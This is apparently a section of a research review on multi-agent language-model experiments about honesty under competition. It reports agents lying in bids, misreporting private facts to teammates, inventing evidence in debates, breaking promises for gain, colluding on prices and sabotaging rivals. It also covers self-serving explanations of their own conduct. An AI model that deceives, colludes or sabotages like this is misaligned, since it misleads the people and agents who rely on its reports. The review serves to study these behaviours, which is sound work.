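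Some agents received advice before rewriting their instructions. One version encouraged deception, and another told them not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. When advised not to lie, Gemini still won every bid, and only about 40% of turns contained a falsehood, compared with 82% without advice. However, each session contained more than 5 false claims, compared with about 3.7 without advice. The paper interprets this increase as the greater rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but the measure counts false claims, so the agents seem to have made more false claims in fewer turns.

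### Debating to win or to find the answer

Debaters usually see the same question and have no private facts, so it is harder to tell whether an inflated claim is a lie. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery rather than lying. Four leading models of the time discussed a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the prompt added that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". In some runs, a judge outside the debate also commented on the proposals after each round.

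A language model rated the debaters' conduct, and the table combines its ratings into one score. The other figures show accuracy for the search questions and, for the other two tasks, how well evidence from a web search supported the claims. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | With the threat | With the threat and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Competitive conduct | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
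| | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals | Competitive conduct | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| | Factual support | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Competitive conduct | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factual support | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The threat produced much more boasting on the two open-ended tasks, which had no correct answer to check it against. The fall in factual support is a closer measure of false reporting than the boasting is, although a debater can make an unsupported claim without knowing it is false. A fair judge partly reversed both effects on the open-ended tasks. On the search questions, the judge made the debate calmer but halved accuracy, possibly because debaters became less willing to suggest speculative answers. A judge who favoured particular agents regardless of what they wrote mainly encouraged flattery.

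*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares competitive debate with two versions in which the debaters shared a goal. The debaters had to decide whether another model's answer contained a mistake. In the competitive version, they took opposite sides and tried to convince a judge. In the consensus version, they tried to agree. In the collaborative version, they tried to supply evidence the other had missed, and conceded correct points.

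The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over ten runs. The scoring gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. In methods that used a judge, the first model in each pair also filled that role.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

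Competitive debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, while debaters who sought consensus tended to repeat each other. An independent rater found the largest share of supported claims in the collaborative debates and the largest share of contradicted claims in the competitive ones. When the partner was the much weaker Mistral-Small, collaboration scored 79.8, slightly below GPT-4o-mini working alone but above Llama-3.1-70B working alone (77.3).

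These results do not show that a zero-sum payoff makes agents dishonest. When two debaters must take opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, one must defend the wrong answer. Removing that requirement could explain much of the 20-point gap between competition and consensus. Besides changing the goal, the collaborative version checked quotations against the source, asked debaters to look for flaws in their own claims, and skipped the debate if they already agreed. Chen and colleagues tested the last change separately and found that it helped the competitive version but did not close the gap.

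Chen and colleagues' proofs also favour collaboration by definition, because they judge competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. A competitive debate can always settle into uninformative messages, but so can a debate in which everybody shares the same payoff, as in the earlier analysis of cheap talk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments have found competitive debate informative.

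### Private facts inside a team

In the map experiment from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, described earlier, an informed agent misreported more than half of the cell values to a teammate that chose first. Both agents had instructions to maximise the team's total score first and their own score second. The rate of false reports ranged from 37.5% to 75% across the eight runs.

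The first round of the paper's example shows what the lies achieved.

| True value | Reported value | Who took the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | The informed agent |
| 1 | 2 | Its teammate |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| −1 | −1 | Nobody |

If the informed agent had been honest, its teammate would presumably have taken the 2 and left it the 1. The team would have scored 3 either way. Over the example's four rounds, the informed agent scored 8 and its teammate 4. Honesty would probably have reversed those scores without changing the team's total.

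The lie followed the agent's instructions, which put the team's total first and the agent's own score second. Lying left the total unchanged and raised the agent's own score. If the team total had been its only goal, the agent would have gained nothing by lying. All eight runs used the same pair of goals, so they can't show whether a pure team reward would have made the reports honest or whether a rank reward would have made them less honest.

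Not all the false reports fit this explanation. In the last round of the example, the informed agent reported that a hazard worth −1 was worth 1. Its teammate chose a different cell, but the team would have lost points if the teammate had believed the report and moved to the hazard. Some of the reports may therefore have been careless, or the agent may have lied more than its goals required.

### Traders that rarely lied

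In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) found very little lying in a setting that seems to encourage it. In their simulated trading firm, two traders work under a manager, who answers to a founder. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct plays all four roles. In each of ten rounds, a trader receives a private market signal that is right 70% of the time and decides whether to share it with the other trader. Both then trade and report their positions to the manager, who never sees the actual positions.

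Under their instructions, the traders work for the firm, but it evaluates them on individual profit, budget and rank. This gives them a reason to withhold a good signal from a rival, and possibly a reason to misreport.

In the first version, a fixed rule adjusted the traders' budgets according to what they had actually done, so a false report gained them nothing. In the second, the manager divided a fixed amount of capital between them based on their reports. Each version covered 1,200 trader decisions.

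| | Reports cannot affect capital | Reports can affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 23 (1.9%) | 4 (0.3%) |
| Withheld a signal that would have helped the firm | 63 (5.2%) | 47 (3.9%) |

False reports were rarer in the second version, though they should have been more common if traders lied for capital. The difference would be too large to attribute to chance if every decision were independent, but decisions within the same ten-round episode are not. Each episode contains 20 trader decisions, so a few unusual episodes could account for most of the 23 false reports. Eleven of the 23 reports came from the second lowest of five pressure levels, and none came from the highest.

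The comparison is a weak test of whether agents lie when lying is rewarded, because lying may not have been rewarded. Only three of the four false reports in the second version came before the manager divided the capital, and in those cases the liars lost an average of 0.033 out of a pot of 2. Three cases are too few to show whether lying was profitable. The traders may also not have realised that their reports mattered, since their general instructions were the same in both versions and did not explain how the firm set budgets.

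Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that rank and rivalry alone make a model lie. The traders knew that rank mattered and held facts their manager could not check, yet they almost always reported those facts correctly. They also usually shared signals that could help a rival.

Traders withheld signals slightly more often under pressure when their reports could not affect capital, but not clearly more often when they could. The instructions given to the founder ranged from asking for steady work to announcing that the trader at the bottom would lose capital every round. Only the founder saw these instructions, so they could reach the traders only through the manager. When reports could not affect capital, traders withheld signals in 1.7% of decisions without pressure and 6.1% with it. When reports could affect capital, the figures were 3.3% and 4.1%, a difference that could easily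 be due to chance.

Pressure had a clearer effect on the manager. The average gap between the two traders' capital was 0.55 when the founder's instructions attached no consequences to performance and 0.85 when they did. Only 0.3% of the manager's messages contained one of the phrases that Zhang and colleagues had listed as threats to a trader's capital, although their lists missed some threats that were worded differently.

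The manager's reviews were mostly vague rather than false. Only 224 of 1,080 had a clear tone and came with a change in capital. In 66 of these, the manager praised a trader while cutting that trader's capital, but overall its tone matched the change more often than chance would predict. Someone who read only the reviews could miss how much the manager was favouring one trader, even though few reviews contradicted the change in capital. The size of the effect is uncertain, because much of it came from one level of pressure and Zhang and colleagues chose the grouping after the study.

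### Promises that harm the group and promises that don't

Because breaking a promise can help everyone, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts broken promises by their effects on the agent that broke them and on the group, assuming that all the other agents kept theirs.

| Type of broken promise | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No harm |
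| Selfish | Gains | Harm |
| Altruistic | No gain | Benefit |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No benefit |

Suppose several players have promised to volunteer for an unpleasant job that needs only one person. If one player backs out and another still volunteers, she saves herself the effort and the job gets done, so her choice counts as a win-win. If nobody else volunteers, backing out leaves everyone worse off and counts as sabotage. She may have hoped that someone else would step in, so the label describes the result rather than her intention.

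A public fund gives players a selfish reason to break promises. Suppose four players can pay into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among them. A player who promised 5 tokens and pays nothing keeps the 5 and loses only 2.5 from her share of the fund, while the group as a whole loses 5.

Nine models played six games of this kind in groups of three to five. Each model saw what every player had promised, then chose its action privately. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, and most of the broken promises benefited the model that broke them. Models that broke promises at similar rates differed in how often doing so also harmed the group.

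Shi and colleagues assigned these promises to the models so that every model would face the same choices. A model that ignored its promises would break many of them by accident. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six. If the promises cover the options evenly, such a model would break half of them in the first group and five sixths in the second, or two thirds overall. The observed rate of 56.6% is lower.

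The models responded to payoffs. In the games with two actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. But most models usually gave no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. They may have just picked the action with the best payoff, as they would have if no one had made promises. Running the same games without promises would show how much the promises restrained them.

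### Do the agents respond to incentives or to wording?

The experiments varied very different things, and several changed the wording while leaving the payoff alone.

| Experiment | What it measured | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Messages for an audience | False claims | Training on winning messages |
| Bidding | False claims about private facts | Permission to deceive, advice, and a chance to revise the strategy |
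| Debate under threat | Boasting, hostility and factual support | The threat and the type of judge |
| Collaborative debate | Mistakes found and quality of claims | The goal, together with the rules of debate |
| Shared map | False reports to a teammate | Nothing |
| Trading firm | False reports and withheld signals | Who controls capital, and the founder's demands |
| Assigned promises | Broken promises | The game, the group size and the promises |

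In the bidding experiment, prompts that explicitly allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves raised the share of proposals with falsehoods by 14 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model, even though the contract and the private facts stayed the same. The bidders won about as often as before, so the extra lies brought them no obvious benefit.

A price-fixing test in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* also held payoffs fixed. Three sellers set prices for ten rounds, and the cheapest made the sale. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in none of five when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient, long-term personality. With so few runs, chance could explain the differences, but changing the agents' personality may matter even when the possible profits stay the same.

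Other tests in the same paper, in which agents did not have to report anything, suggest that payoffs also affect how agents treat each other. Three agents needed 30 hours on a shared computer, but only 20 were cheap. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other, and the second could not afford to finish. When it cost $80, the alliance was short-lived and fewer runs ended with an agent unable to finish.

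The order of the queue, rather than favouritism towards a group, may explain this alliance. The second agent was already next in line, so the first never promoted it. In some runs the first agent expected the same profit either way and still promoted the third. It reasoned that this "introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me", which is closer to sabotage than to loyalty.

Ma and colleagues found a similar motive when debaters voted on whose proposal was worst. As agents were eliminated over the rounds, voters increasingly gave opponents bad reviews to protect themselves. Yet peer voting reduced boasting and hostility in the debate, so agents may have competed through their votes instead.

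Imitation is another possible explanation, because agents that read one another's messages can pick up bad habits without calculating what benefits them. It can't explain falsehoods in the single proposals in the bidding experiment, since neither bidder saw the other's. When bidders could read and challenge each other's claims, the share of turns with falsehoods was roughly the same as when they couldn't. The debaters under threat saw one another's earlier proposals, so some of their boasting may have spread through imitation.

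A competitive role isn't enough to produce lies either, since the traders also had one. The bidders may have lied more because they had to persuade, and sales talk often exaggerates, whereas the traders only had to record a position. The difference may also arise because the gain from lying was easier to see in some experiments than in others. The agent with the map knew exactly which cells were worth more, while a trader had to guess how a manager would respond to its report. Zhou and colleagues' experiment on confidence fits this explanation, since models misreported more often when they could look up what each report would earn.

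Asking the models about their motives does not help much. After bidding, Qwen explained that it had followed its instructions to win, and Kimi called its false claims bluffing, a normal part of bargaining. Both answers suggest role-play, but such explanations can change with the question. Ma and colleagues asked each debater to explain its conduct after telling it that it had won, and again after telling it that it had lost. OpenAI's o3 blamed the rules for its excessive competitiveness 7% of the time when told it had won and 86% when told it had lost. Claude Opus 4 did so 42% of the time when told it had won and 2% when told it had lost.

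None of these experiments keeps an agent and its private facts the same while changing only its reward, from its own score to a team total to a prize for rank. The trading-firm experiment came closest, but it changed who controlled the capital and kept the traders' stated goals the same. Zhou and colleagues held each agent's evidence fixed while changing the reward, but never offered the agents a share in a team's success.
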